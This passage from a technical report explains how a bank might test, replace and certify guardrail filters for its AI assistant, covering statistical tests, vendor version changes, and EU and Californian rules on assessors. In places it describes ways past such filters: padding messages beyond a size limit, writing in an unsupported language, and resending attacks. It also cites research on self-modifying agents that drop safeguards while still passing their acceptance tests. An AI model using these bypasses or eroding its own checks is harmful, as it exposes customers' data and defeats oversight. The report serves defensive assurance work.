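n = [(1.645 × √(0.95 × 0.05) + 0.842 × √(0.90 × 0.10)) / 0.05]² ≈ 150

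where 1.645 corresponds to the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.842 to the 80% power.

With 150 attacks, the bank would raise the alarm at 13 or more misses. An unchanged filter would reach that threshold about 4% of the time, and a filter whose catch rate had fallen to 90% would reach it about 75% of the time. This power is slightly below 80% because the bank can only set the alarm at a whole number of misses. With 180 attacks and an alarm at 15 misses, the power reaches 80%.

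A filter can pass the bridging test without meeting the bank's contract. A filter with twelve misses in 150 would pass, but the contract test, which enforces a 10% limit on the miss rate, allows at most nine in 154. A filter passes the bridging test unless there is clear evidence that it has got worse, but it passes the contract test only if there is clear evidence that its miss rate is below the limit. A bridging test is therefore suitable only where the bank already has good reason to expect little change.

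The calculation also treats the old 95% as exact. If that figure came from a sample of similar size, the bank would need about 340 attacks in each test. If the old system still runs, the bank can send the same attacks through both systems and count the outcomes that changed, which usually takes fewer attacks.

Testing more classes takes more attacks and raises the chance of a false alarm. Eight classes at 150 attacks each require 1,200 attacks, and the chance of at least one false alarm is more than one in four even if nothing has changed. Before acting on an alarm, the bank should retest the affected class with fresh attacks. Testing an output filter requires harmful replies, so if only one attack in ten gets such a reply from the new model, collecting 150 takes about 1,500 attempts per class.

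A sample of 300 harmless messages is enough to reveal a rise in the false positive rate from 1% to 15%, similar to the worst rise Shire and Kim saw. The filter would block about 45 of the messages instead of three.

### RobotCorp's stricter rule

In Barrett and colleagues' example, a fictional robot company called RobotCorp must validate the new combination of model version, supporting software and permissions whenever any of them changes. The rule gives the company no discretion to decide that old evidence still holds. Until the new combination passes, the coding agent can propose changes to the robots' software but can't merge them into the product. The overall safety claim lasts three months, and RobotCorp keeps it current during that time by revalidating after each update.

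The rule's main advantage is that nobody has to decide whether an update is minor. The update behind Shire and Kim's worst result was a public release that might have looked routine. The time limit also helps with changes the bank doesn't make itself. As Lee and colleagues warn, a model's supplier may update it without notice, and then nothing would trigger the bank's revalidation. An expiry date at least means that someone has to check again within three months.

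Barrett and colleagues did not work out how much of a burden the rule would be. At the bank, an equivalent rule would let the assistant prepare payments after an update but not send them until it was revalidated. If the supplier updated the model every month and each revalidation took a week, staff would have to send payments by hand for almost a quarter of the year. Repeating the 80 hours of adaptive testing in the bank's test plan each month would take 960 hours a year. Some of that work would be wasted, because the input filter would still give the same verdicts on the same messages. The bank might also put off updates that fix security flaws to avoid the tests.

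The rule is probably worth its cost for payments, since a single mistake can lose money that the bank can't recover. It also makes sense for an activation monitor after any fine-tuning, given how many of Duan's probes failed, but quantization calls only for a spot check. Applying the rule to an input filter that guards questions about fees would cost a lot and reveal little. The bank could therefore apply it only to the payment tool, so that after an update customers can still ask about their accounts while an employee approves each payment.

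## Replacing one component with another

Vendor B's input filter costs less than vendor A's, its certificate uses the same threat catalogue, and it stops the same share of attacks in testing. The bank would like to swap the filters without rewriting its safety case. Whether it can do so depends on what the safety case requires of the filter and which attacks each filter stops, and the bank can't determine either from the certificates.

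### The rule for a safe swap

In contract theory, one component can safely replace another if its contract refines the old one. Delahaye and Caillaud explain this as assuming less and guaranteeing more, though equality will do. If the old contract is (A₁, G₁) and the new one is (A₂, G₂), the new one refines the old when

A₂ ⊇ A₁ and G₂ ⊆ G₁

The new filter must work in every environment where the old one had to work, and it must not do anything there that the old guarantee ruled out. *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) first adjusts each guarantee so that runs outside the contract's assumptions count as acceptable. Otherwise B's filter could fail the comparison because of how it handles Spanish, even though A's contract guarantees nothing about Spanish.

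Any filter that meets the new contract then meets the old one too, so the parts of the safety case that relied only on the old contract still hold. Refinement also holds when components are combined. If B's filter and monitor each refine A's, the new pair refines the old pair, so the bank can compare the products one at a time.

A's contract covers English and Polish messages of up to 1,000 words and allows the filter to miss up to 10% of requests for another customer's data. Suppose B's filter also accepts Spanish, handles messages of up to 2,000 words and is guaranteed to miss at most 8% of these requests. It satisfies the rule on these points, provided the 8% limit applies to messages like those in A's annex. If it accepted only 500 words, it would fail, however few attacks it missed.

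The rule only requires a replacement to do what A promised, even if A's filter does better. If A's filter misses 5% of attacks, a replacement that misses 9% still satisfies the rule but lets through nearly twice as many.

### Two certificates from one catalogue

Two products can pass tests based on the same catalogue and still check for different things. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines 13 categories of harmful content. Its "hate" category covers only hatred based on traits such as race, religion and disability, so hatred of chess players counts as harassment. Microsoft has four categories, each with four severity levels, and none is called harassment. A pass on "hate" may therefore cover different messages in the two products.

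To compare guard models with different labels, *UniGuard* (2026) reduces every label to safe or unsafe. This makes the totals comparable, but a filter gets full credit even if it flags a request for someone else's bank balance as harassment. If the bank's software responds to a harassment flag with only a warning, the request would still go through.

Performance also varies widely between categories. In *Poly-Guard* (2025), guard models tested on Instagram's domain averaged an F1 score of 0.715 for hate speech but 0.273 for identity misrepresentation, which a bank has more reason to worry about. F1 combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

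Headline figures for guard models are hard to compare because the models may apply different thresholds for blocking a request. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) swapped the guard model in a research assistant and kept the main model fixed. With GPT-5 as the guard, the system stopped 62.53% of attacks and refused 5.90% of harmless requests. With GPT-4o, it stopped 53.61% of attacks and refused 3.73% of harmless requests. GPT-5 may be better at distinguishing attacks from harmless requests, or it may just be stricter with both.

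Even a single product's input limit can change over time. Google Cloud's *Model Armor release notes* put the limit for its prompt-injection filter at 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in May 2025 and 65,536 in August 2026. Model Armor skips text above 4 MB, so if the host treats a skipped check as a pass, an attacker can defeat the filter by padding a message past that size. Cloudflare's *Usage considerations*, as of February 2025, described a stricter policy for cases where the guard model doesn't answer, under which Cloudflare blocks the request if the customer has set any category to block.

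The bank has Polish customers, so language support matters immediately. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists only English, French and Spanish for the Classic tier of Amazon's guardrails. Google's notes list nine languages in which it tested Model Armor, and Polish isn't one of them. Either product could pass a test in English and still rely on assumptions that aren't in A's contract.

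### The same total, different attacks

Suppose the bank has dealt with these differences and runs both filters on the same 1,000 catalogue attacks. Each filter stops 950.

| | B stops | B misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stops | 910 | 40 | 950 |
| A misses | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

McNemar's test is a standard way to compare two classifiers on the same cases. It ignores the cases on which they agree. If b is the number of attacks that only A misses and c the number that only B misses, then

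χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 40)² / 80 = 0

The value would have to exceed 3.84 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test shows no difference. The test compares only how many attacks each filter misses, and here the totals are equal. But if the bank switches, 40 attacks that A used to stop will get past B. Someone who failed with one of them last month can send it again and get through. The 40 attacks that B newly stops don't make up for this, since an attacker needs only one that works.

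If the bank had only separate test reports, each giving a catch rate of 95%, it would know only that the new filter misses between zero and 50 of the attacks that A catches. A paired comparison runs both filters on the same cases and identifies those attacks, so staff can read them. The bank should also run A twice. If A's verdicts vary between runs, some of the 40 missed attacks may be due to that variation rather than to the change of filter.

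The results could break down by harm as follows:

| Harm | Attacks | Missed by both | Missed only by A | Missed only by B | A's miss rate | B's miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for another customer's data | 300 | 2 | 3 | 33 | 1.7% | 11.7% |
| All other attacks | 700 | 8 | 37 | 7 | 6.4% | 2.1% |

For the data requests alone, χ² is 30² / 36 = 25, and B's miss rate is above the contract's 10% limit. This does not show in the total because B does better on everything else.

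Where the bank gets the attacks can also determine the result. If it takes them from A's log of blocked messages, A has stopped every one, so B can at best match it. Reports of successful fraud have the opposite problem, because they contain only attacks that A missed. The bank needs attacks collected without using either filter.

### How much worse is acceptable?

A small test can easily fail to detect a large difference between two components. Suppose component A misses one of 20 attacks, and component B misses the same one and three more. B's miss rate is 20% and A's is 5%, yet the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.25, far from significant.

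A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof on B. The bank decides in advance on the largest increase in the miss rate that it would accept, called the non-inferiority margin. B passes only if the results rule out a larger increase. For n attacks, the 95% upper limit on the increase is roughly

(c − b)/n + 1.645 × √(b + c − (c − b)²/n) / n

For all 1,000 attacks, this gives a limit of about 1.5 percentage points, so B passes with a margin of two points but fails with a margin of one. For the 300 data requests, the limit is about 13 points, so B fails at any margin the bank could justify.

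A smaller margin requires a larger test. If the two filters are equally good but disagree on 8% of attacks, a test with a margin of half a percentage point would need about 8,700 attacks, and B would still fail about half the time by chance. The bank may have to accept a wider margin and add a short list of attacks that B must always stop, such as those that have already cost customers money.

Margins also add up. If each replacement is allowed a miss rate two points higher than the last, five replacements could raise the miss rate by ten points. B therefore has to meet the original contract limit as well as the margin.

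### Moving from A to B

The bank first records the exact versions of both filters, their policy files and the assistant's model. Otherwise, the effect of an update during the comparison could be mistaken for a difference between the vendors' filters.

The bank then maps B's categories to A's, using messages close to the boundaries between categories. Snowflake's *Choosing the Right Jev-Class Model for Your SQL Pipeline* reports tests on banking queries. One classifier, Laya, matched the reference labels 95.31% of the time for broad categories but 81.67% for closely related kinds of payment request. Reversing or shuffling the list of labels changed four of its 60 answers on the closely related kinds. The mapping shows where the definitions differ, but the bank has to decide which definition it wants.

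The bank can't copy A's threshold, because a score of 0.5 may mean something else in B's filter. Instead, it can run B on a sample of its own harmless traffic and choose the threshold at which B blocks the same share as A, here 3%. The choice of threshold can change which product looks better. In *Classifying Emails with Jev and the OpenAI Decisions API*, the email security company Abnormal compared 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails. Larger models generally had higher overall scores, but when 99% of flagged emails had to be real attacks, every open model that Abnormal hosted itself caught only a small fraction of the attacks. Matching A's share of blocks sets B's false-positive rate but doesn't measure its miss rate.

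The next step is the paired test, run on messages that were not used to set the threshold. It shows which known attacks the bank would stop catching, but it doesn't measure how well B would resist an attacker who adapts to it. B may perform better in its first weeks than it does later, because attackers who have had months to learn A's weaknesses have not yet had time to learn B's. The bank should therefore repeat the adaptive test on B.

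After that, the bank can run B silently. B receives a copy of every message and records a verdict, but only A's verdict takes effect. Two weeks of this would cover 140,000 messages, enough to measure B's false positives, delays and errors well. Only about 280 would be attacks. At the rates in the example, B would miss about 11 attacks that A stopped, and about three would get past both filters undetected. If the filters share half of their wrongful blocks, staff would have to find the 11 among some 2,100 harmless messages that A also blocked and B allowed. Silent running also can't show how customers or attackers would respond to B's refusals, because they never see those refusals.

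It can expose a faulty connection, however. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor*, the documentation for a plug-in that connects Kong's gateway to Google's filter, lists a September 2026 fix for a bug that had stopped Kong's guardrail plug-ins from extracting the prompt from some kinds of request. A filter can't flag text it doesn't receive, so the bank should investigate if B flags almost nothing.

The bank then repeats the installation checks and tests B together with the model and the other safeguards. *Masked Erosion* (2026) studied self-modifying AI agents that can lose redundant safeguards and still pass their acceptance tests. In these experiments, the harm appeared after a change of model. Across 11 versions of the system, harm after one layer failed predicted harm after the change fairly well (rank correlation 0.80, uncertainty range 0.45 to 0.94). The bank can switch off each safeguard in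 turn in a test environment to see what the others stop. This will reveal missing backup for the attacks it tries, but not for new ones.

AWS recommends starting the switch with noncritical workloads. The bank could begin with customers who can't send payments through the assistant. It should assign each account to one filter. If it assigned each message at random, an attacker could resend an attack until it reached the filter that misses it, and 90 of the 1,000 attacks would work instead of 50. A first stage with 5% of customers would reveal crashes and complaints, but with about one attack a day, it would reveal almost nothing about missed attacks.

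The bank also needs to be able to switch back to A, so it keeps A installed and decides beforehand what would trigger a return, such as wrongful blocks above 4%. SecureIQLab gives full marks for policy management only to products with features such as version control and rollback. Rolling back can't undo the leak of a customer's balance, but after the switch A can keep running without blocking anything and flag for staff any messages that B may have missed.

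### When the vendor changes the filter

When a vendor updates a cloud filter, it has replaced that filter, whether or not it tells its customers. Donoher (2025), in *Updates to content filtering*, described a prompt that triggered Microsoft's self-harm filter about 60% of the time in July. A few weeks later, the same prompt consistently got through with the same settings. A volunteer moderator replied that Microsoft publishes no changelog for the filter and can adjust it without changing the API version. In *Content Filter Severity Downgrade* (2026), another customer reported that messages once blocked as "high" severity now passed as "low". These are customers' accounts, and the moderator doesn't speak for Microsoft. But in February 2026, Microsoft itself announced a change to its phone number detection that took effect without any action by customers.

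The bank's daily check with a fixed set of messages should catch many such changes. If an update alters the verdict on 1% of messages, a random set of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one affected message. Comparing scores can reveal more changes, since a score can move from 0.55 to 0.90 without changing the verdict. If verdicts vary from run to run, the bank has to send each message several times. Without any change to the filter, a message it blocks 60% of the time would get through ten times in a row only about once in 10,000 series of ten.

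Version pinning, which means staying on a chosen version, prevents some of these surprises. Google Cloud's *Set the filter version*, Oracle's *Pin a Guardrails Version in OCI Generative AI* (2026), AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* and Lakera's *Container version* (2026) offer different amounts of control:

| Provider | What the customer can fix | What can still change | Detail about changes |
|---|---|---|---|
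| Google Cloud | A numbered version, shown in each response | Filters for sensitive data and malicious links, which have no version | A short description and date |
| Oracle | A numbered version | The default, for customers who don't choose | A short description |
| OpenAI | A dated model | The model behind the "latest" name | Accuracy figures for each category, from 2024 |
| AWS | A snapshot of its own settings | Possibly the model, which the snapshot isn't said to include | A comparison of two tiers |
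| Lakera | The software release it installs | Nothing until it installs another | A line or two, without error rates |

Even a version number can be an unreliable guide to whether a component's behaviour has changed. Google says that a numbered version always behaves the same, but Google Cloud's *Model Armor filter version history* lists a November 2026 improvement to attack detection under v4, eight weeks after v4's release. The bank should therefore record dates as well as version numbers. Oracle's move from 1.0.0 to 1.0.1 would conventionally indicate a minor fix, but Oracle says the update improved accuracy, so some verdicts must have changed. Developers can also use a version that changes over time without intending to. *OpenAI Moderation*, Mozilla.ai's guide to its connector for OpenAI's filter, gives "latest" as the default.

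A pinned version also expires. Google keeps an old version available for 90 days after a new one becomes "Stable", then switches customers who haven't moved to the Stable version. The bank has to finish its comparison within those 90 days. It can't rely on the first date it's given for the change, because Google first planned to promote v3 on 31 August 2026 and did so in most regions on 18 September.

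Pinning also delays protection against new attacks. Suppose a new jailbreak accounts for five of the bank's 20 daily attacks. The pinned filter stops one of the five, and the update would stop four. Over two weeks of testing, the pinned filter would let through 42 attacks that the update would have stopped. If the update instead let through another 4% of existing attacks, as in the swap from A to B, installing it immediately would let through about 11 more attacks in the same period. The bank may still prefer to wait if those 11 could cause much more harm than the 42.

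Vendors can make the choice easier. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes a guardrail that went through six rounds of retraining. Each round started from the same base model and included examples of earlier threats, and the developers scored the guardrail on each threat scenario separately. They could discard a bad round by going back to the previous version. With scores like these from vendor A, the bank could aim its bridging tests at the scenarios where the guardrail's performance had got worse.

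### Running both at once

For an urgent update, the bank can run the old and new versions together and block a message if either one flags it. Every attack that the old version stopped still fails, and the bank gets the new protection before it finishes testing. It can do the same with A and B, but more customers will face wrongful blocks. If each filter alone wrongly blocks 300 messages a day, the options are:

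| Rule | Attacks that get through, of 1,000 | Harmless messages blocked per day |
|---|---|---|
| Use one filter | 50 | 300 |
| Block if either flags the message | 10 | 300 to 600 |
| Block only if both flag it | 90 | 0 to 300 |

The contract's 4% limit allows about 400 wrongful blocks a day. The either-filter rule stays within that limit only if the filters wrongly block at least 200 of the same messages each day, which the bank could check by silent running. The bank could raise both thresholds to reduce the blocks, but it would then have to measure the misses again. It could also use the stricter rule only for messages that might lead to a payment.

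Safety products from different vendors can rely on the same model. UiPath's *May 2026* (2026) announces guardrails for harmful content that run on Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety. A company that bought them to back up Microsoft's own filter might pay for two products that miss much of the same content, so the bank should ask vendor B whose model its filter uses.

Running both filters also means that either service can time out and that two companies receive every customer message. The bank will probably want to switch A off eventually. When it does, the 40 attacks that only A stopped will get through, unless vendor B has fixed the serious ones or the bank has covered them with its own rules.

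## Who issues the certificate and when it lapses

The bank has been comparing certified filters, but a real vendor would have trouble getting such a certificate at the end of 2026, because no recognised body appears to certify that a language filter stays below a stated miss rate. Assessors will examine a company's procedures, a finished chat assistant or how a maker manages a product's risks.

### What assessors offer

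The British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, launched three assessment schemes on 14 October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management*. BSI was already certifying companies against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI.

| What BSI examines | Scheme | What the bank would learn about vendor A's filter |
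|---|---|---|
| A company's management system | ISO/IEC 42001 certification | Vendor A has procedures for managing AI |
| A finished application | Performance assessment for language-model applications | How the bank's whole assistant performs with the filter installed |
| A product, model, module or system | AI risk management assessment | How well vendor A identifies and controls the filter's risks |
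| A high-risk biometric system | Pilot assessment under the EU's AI Act | Nothing |

The risk management scheme comes closest to what the bank needs, because BSI will apply it to a single module. But a filter that misses 5% of attacks and one that misses 40% could both pass if their makers measured and managed those risks equally well. The application scheme does test performance, including the effect of guardrails. Biometric Update lists correct answers, factual consistency, relevance, toxicity and summary quality among the scheme's measures, but not resistance to attackers.

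DEKRA, SGS and several TÜV companies sell similar services. Biometric Update warns that the services aren't interchangeable and suggests asking what the assessor examined and against which requirements, who did the work, and who will recognise the result.

The closest thing to a recognised assessment of an add-on component dates from November 2026. FIOR, a British security company, sells a gateway that checks AI agents' identities and permissions and blocks unauthorised actions. NCC Group, a security consultancy, assessed 72 security claims about the gateway using a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It found no unmet claims and one area of doubt, about accessibility, according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The gateway is more like the bank's £500 payment rule than a language filter, because it can allow or block an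 action based on permissions without interpreting what a customer means.

The assessment covers version 26.2, which FIOR released on 12 November, four days before it announced the result. FIOR's founder said the process took under six months, so NCC Group may have started on an earlier build. A buyer should ask which checks NCC Group repeated on the released version.

### The filter under the EU's AI Act

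The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "safety component" as a part of a product or AI system that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. A filter that stops a chat assistant from giving suicide instructions arguably meets this definition. A filter that keeps customers from seeing each other's balances probably doesn't, unless a court reads "safety function" broadly.

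Meeting the Act's definition of a safety component has few consequences by itself. The Act's strictest requirements for permitted systems apply to those it classes as "high-risk". A safety component is high-risk mainly when it is part of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, such as certain machines or medical devices. Annex III lists other high-risk uses, including safety components in critical infrastructure. The Act's introductory text excludes components meant only for cybersecurity from that entry, which could leave out some products sold as AI firewalls. An assistant that answers questions about fees falls into neither group, even if the bank offers it to customers in the EU.

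EU law requires an outside assessment of some AI components in machinery. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as it stood before the 2026 amendments. A notified body, an outside assessor approved by a national authority, examines a sample of the design, the maker's quality system or an individual unit. The requirement covers safety components with "self-evolving behaviour", but neither the AI Act nor the Machinery Regulation defines that term, so it is unclear whether a classifier that stops learning before sale would count. Locherer and colleagues also find that notified bodies have no accepted method for assessing such components, as they do for traditional software.

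The bank's assistant would become high-risk if the bank used it to assess customers' creditworthiness, which is on the Annex III list. Even then, the bank could carry out the conformity assessment itself, because the 2024 text requires a notified body only for certain biometric systems on that list. The Act would therefore not require an outside certificate for the assistant or its filter.

It would, however, affect the bank's agreement with vendor A. Under Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, must agree in writing with its component suppliers on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. Most suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt. The component contract could include these terms, but the Act doesn't set a maximum miss rate for a filter.

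### Planned and unplanned changes

Article 25 also makes anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider, if the system remains high-risk. A substantial modification is a change after release that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. A bank that bought a finished loan assistant and added its own filter could therefore take over the seller's legal duties, depending on the filter's effect. A filter that only logged messages would probably change nothing relevant, but one that often blocked truthful answers about an applicant's debts could make the credit assessments less accurate.

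Article 43 exempts changes to systems that keep learning after release if the provider determined the changes in advance, assessed them and described them in the technical documentation. Since the definition also excludes planned changes, a provider could try the same approach for ordinary updates. The plan would have to be specific enough for an assessor to check. The bank's plan might allow vendor A to retrain the filter on new attacks, provided that the languages and text format stay the same and the new version passes the original tests, but permission to "improve the filter" would be too vague.

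An amendment known as the Omnibus has postponed these requirements. Biometric Update reports that the date for Annex III systems moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products under EU product-safety law, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review. The Omnibus also made other changes, so a supplier should check an article's current wording before relying on the 2024 text.

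### American rules for assessors

California regulates AI auditors but does not require companies to hire one. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which creates a voluntary higher tier called independent verification organisations (IVOs). From 2029, only registered auditors may perform a "covered AI audit". Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) reports that the governor then ordered the state to open the registry and publish the criteria for IVOs in 2027. A vendor is therefore unlikely to find a designated IVO in 2026.

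Whether the laws cover a filter depends on why it is audited. The law, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), defines a covered audit as one that assesses the controls, processes or systems an AI system needs to comply with state law. An audit of vendor A's filter could qualify if the bank relied on the filter to meet a California privacy duty, but a test of whether the filter met the miss rates in the bank's contract would not.

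The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 also starts with the AI developer. Six technology companies signed it. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The reported terms don't include a certificate for third-party components. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, criticises a "giant loophole" in the accord and asks who audits the auditors. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from stricter requirements.

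AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes two other American schemes. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. Connecticut has created a pilot programme with up to five IVOs. Their certification would help a company in court but would not fully protect it.

### Arguments for and against outside certification

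Supporters argue that companies shouldn't judge their own safety. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said in CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* that the state can't let industry "grade its own homework". Fathom, a non-profit that backed SB 813, wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks, according to its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*. For ordinary harm to people and property, it prefers a voluntary system that rewards participants with market advantage, legal clarity and access to insurance.

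If 50 banks buy the same filter, one good shared test could replace 50 similar ones, and each bank could spend its budget on its own documents, tools and customers. This works only if the testers report the conditions under which their results hold.

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a poorly designed assessment system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect companies more than the public. It cites New York City's 2021 law on audits of AI hiring tools, which appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. A filter certificate could fail similarly if it covered only well-known English jailbreaks and the bank's committee treated it as proof that customers' data was safe.

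The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports the group's concern that a separate state regime would fragment regulation further while national and international standards are still developing. A vendor might then have to pay for several audits of the same filter. SB 813 partly addresses this by directing the state to accept, where practicable, existing audits that meet its requirements.

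### Who pays the certifier

Under SB 813, a company may pay the IVO that assesses it a reasonable market rate, but the payment can't depend on the result. An IVO that fails a vendor could still lose repeat business, since the vendor can choose another assessor next year. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that many assessors are small and risk becoming financially dependent on the AI companies they assess.

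AI Frontiers proposes mandatory liability insurance instead. An insurer that misjudges a risk loses its own money, so it has a stronger reason than a certifier to look for faults. But insurers need loss data to set prices, and there is little for AI filters. An insurer might also accept someone else's certificate, and then the bank would still need to know how the certifier earned its fee.

Buyers could pay for tests together. If 20 banks split the cost of a £100,000 test equally, each would pay £5,000. The certifier would then work for the buyers, who suffer when the filter fails. However, a bank outside the group might wait for the others to pay and then read the result for free.

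A testing company can depend on vendors for revenue even when they don't fund its tests. SecureIQLab says that participation in its AI firewall test doesn't affect scores, but it sells vendors the right to use their results in marketing. A vendor with a poor result has little reason to buy that right, so SecureIQLab can earn more when products do well.

Vendors also have some influence over what is published. They have two weeks to dispute their results and can ask to withdraw until the dispute phase ends, so they can make that request after seeing how they did. SecureIQLab considers such requests only if a product is out of scope or not generally available, or if publication wouldn't serve the public interest. It decides what serves the public interest, which gives it considerable discretion. A certification body could make its record easier to interpret by listing failed and withdrawn products.

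AB 1405 restricts auditors' personal conflicts of interest. Auditors may not assess their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the previous 12 months. Earlier versions of the bill, shown in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job there only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could therefore finish a lenient report on a vendor and apply for a job there the next week.

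### Access and competence

An assessor's independence can conflict with its access. The Center for Democracy and Technology (2025) notes that direct, privileged access can make a company's self-assessment more thorough, while a disinterested outsider can verify the company's claims more credibly. A laboratory that buys a vendor's filter like any other customer can measure the filter's errors but can't inspect the vendor's training records. Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* finds that outside assessors often face barriers to accessing systems, components and documentation.

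*Going pro?* (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, 2025), a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, calls an assessor "second-party" if it has a contract with the company it assesses and "third-party" if it has none. By that definition, an IVO hired by vendor A would be second-party, although people often describe both kinds as independent.

Groves and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work in or around AI assurance. The interviewees agreed that assessors need technical knowledge, legal fluency and experience of risk management, but disagreed about how much of each they need and who should accredit them. Some also feared that technical standards would limit what an assessor looks at. Groves and colleagues conclude that certifying assessors is no "silver bullet", and recommend separate tracks for different specialisms. A person who can judge a social media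 filter may not know when a bank's answer becomes investment advice. Fifteen interviews are too few to establish how common these views are.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, finds that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of the most advanced models. ISC2, which certifies cybersecurity professionals, expects to offer its first AI security exam in early 2027, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* (2026). The exam will cover subjects including AI threats and testing, but it will certify a person's knowledge, so a vendor can't use an employee's certificate as evidence about its filter.

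### When a certificate should lapse

Under the 2024 text of the AI Act, a notified body's certificate can last up to four years for Annex III systems and up to five for AI in regulated products. Both periods are far too long for a filter that attackers try to bypass.

A simple calculation can help to set the period. Suppose vendor A's filter misses 10% of jailbreaks of the kinds in its test and 60% of newer kinds. Each month, newer kinds replace another two percentage points of the jailbreaks sent to the bank. After t months, the miss rate is

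10% × (1 − 0.02t) + 60% × 0.02t = 10% + t percentage points

The filter's miss rate reaches 20%, the contract's limit for jailbreaks, after ten months. If newer kinds of jailbreak replace five percentage points of attacks each month, it reaches that limit in four months. Nobody knows these rates in advance, so a certifier might start with a six-month certificate and adjust the period after seeing how the filter does on new attacks.

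An end date can't deal with sudden changes, which need their own rules. No scheme discussed here has a full set for filters, but one for vendor A's certificate could look like this:

| Event | Effect | Who tells whom |
|---|---|---|
| The end date passes | The certificate expires | Vendor A warns buyers 60 days before |
| A new attack reliably beats the filter | The certifier suspends the affected threat class until it has retested the filter | The finder tells vendor A and the certifier, which tells buyers |
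| Vendor A updates the filter | The certificate doesn't cover the new version, unless the update follows an agreed plan | Vendor A tells the certifier and buyers 30 days before |
| The bank changes the host | The certificate stands, but the bank can't use results whose conditions no longer hold | The bank's developers tell its risk committee |
| The filter contributes to serious harm | The certifier investigates, and may restrict, suspend or withdraw the certificate | The bank tells vendor A and the certifier, which warns other buyers |
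| The certifier loses its accreditation | Another body reviews the certificate | The accreditation body tells vendors and buyers |

The rule for new attacks needs a threshold, because if one success were enough, the certifier would soon have to suspend every certificate. The certifier could use the threshold for adaptive testers in the bank's test plan and suspend the jailbreak results when a single method gets most of 20 fixed requests through. It can announce the suspension without publishing the method.

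A vendor that had to wait weeks for a new certificate after each update might delay an urgent fix. The certifier could instead agree in advance which changes vendor A may make, and run a short test on each new version. But as with retests, each new version is another chance for a bad filter to pass. If 20 versions are all right at the contract's limit and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The certifier should therefore use fresh messages and count failed versions here too.

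A change of host is different because it doesn't make the certificate false. If the bank opens a Spanish service, the certifier's statement about English and Polish messages is still accurate. The bank has to notice that it has left the certified conditions, since the certifier may not know that the bank is a customer.

Continuous checks could reveal problems between these events. Locherer and colleagues recommend using indicators to check whether a safety argument still holds. In their example, developers investigate when a system that detects people misses someone in five successive images. The bank's equivalent would be a daily set of planted attacks, with an investigation whenever the filter misses more than the contract allows.

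### Who has to give notice

Under the AI Act's 2024 text, the provider of a high-risk system generally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident to the authorities, and less time for the most serious ones. A company that uses the system must tell the provider about any serious incident. These duties don't apply to the bank's ordinary assistant, and the reporting article doesn't require a provider to warn other companies that use the same filter.

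California's registered auditors must notify the state within 90 days if their published information, such as their accreditations and services, changes materially. This requirement doesn't cover changes to the products they have audited. AB 1405 requires auditors to give their reports to the companies they audit, so a buyer may have to ask the vendor for a copy. SB 813 lists grounds for suspending an independent verification organization (IVO), including conflicts of interest and false statements in audit reports, but doesn't specify what happens to the IVO's earlier audits.

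The bank's contract with vendor A therefore has to cover notification. Vendor A should promise to report updates, known successful attacks and any change in the certificate's status. The bank should promise to report incidents in enough detail for vendor A to reproduce them, but without customers' names. The certifier needs a contract with vendor A that lets it warn buyers directly, since a vendor about to lose its certificate has a reason to delay telling them.

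### Who answers when a certified filter fails

Suppose the bank launches its Spanish service using vendor A's filter, which returns "not covered" for Spanish. A developer mistakenly treats that result as a pass. An attacker then writes in Spanish and gets a customer's balance.

The customer would normally complain to the bank, which chose the filter and ran the service. The bank would have a weak claim against vendor A, because the filter did what the contract promised and the bank broke its duty to withhold the message. The certifier made no claim about Spanish. Vendor A might be responsible for some or all of the bank's loss if the filter had returned "safe" when it should have returned "not covered", or if vendor A's sales staff had promised that the filter worked in Spanish.

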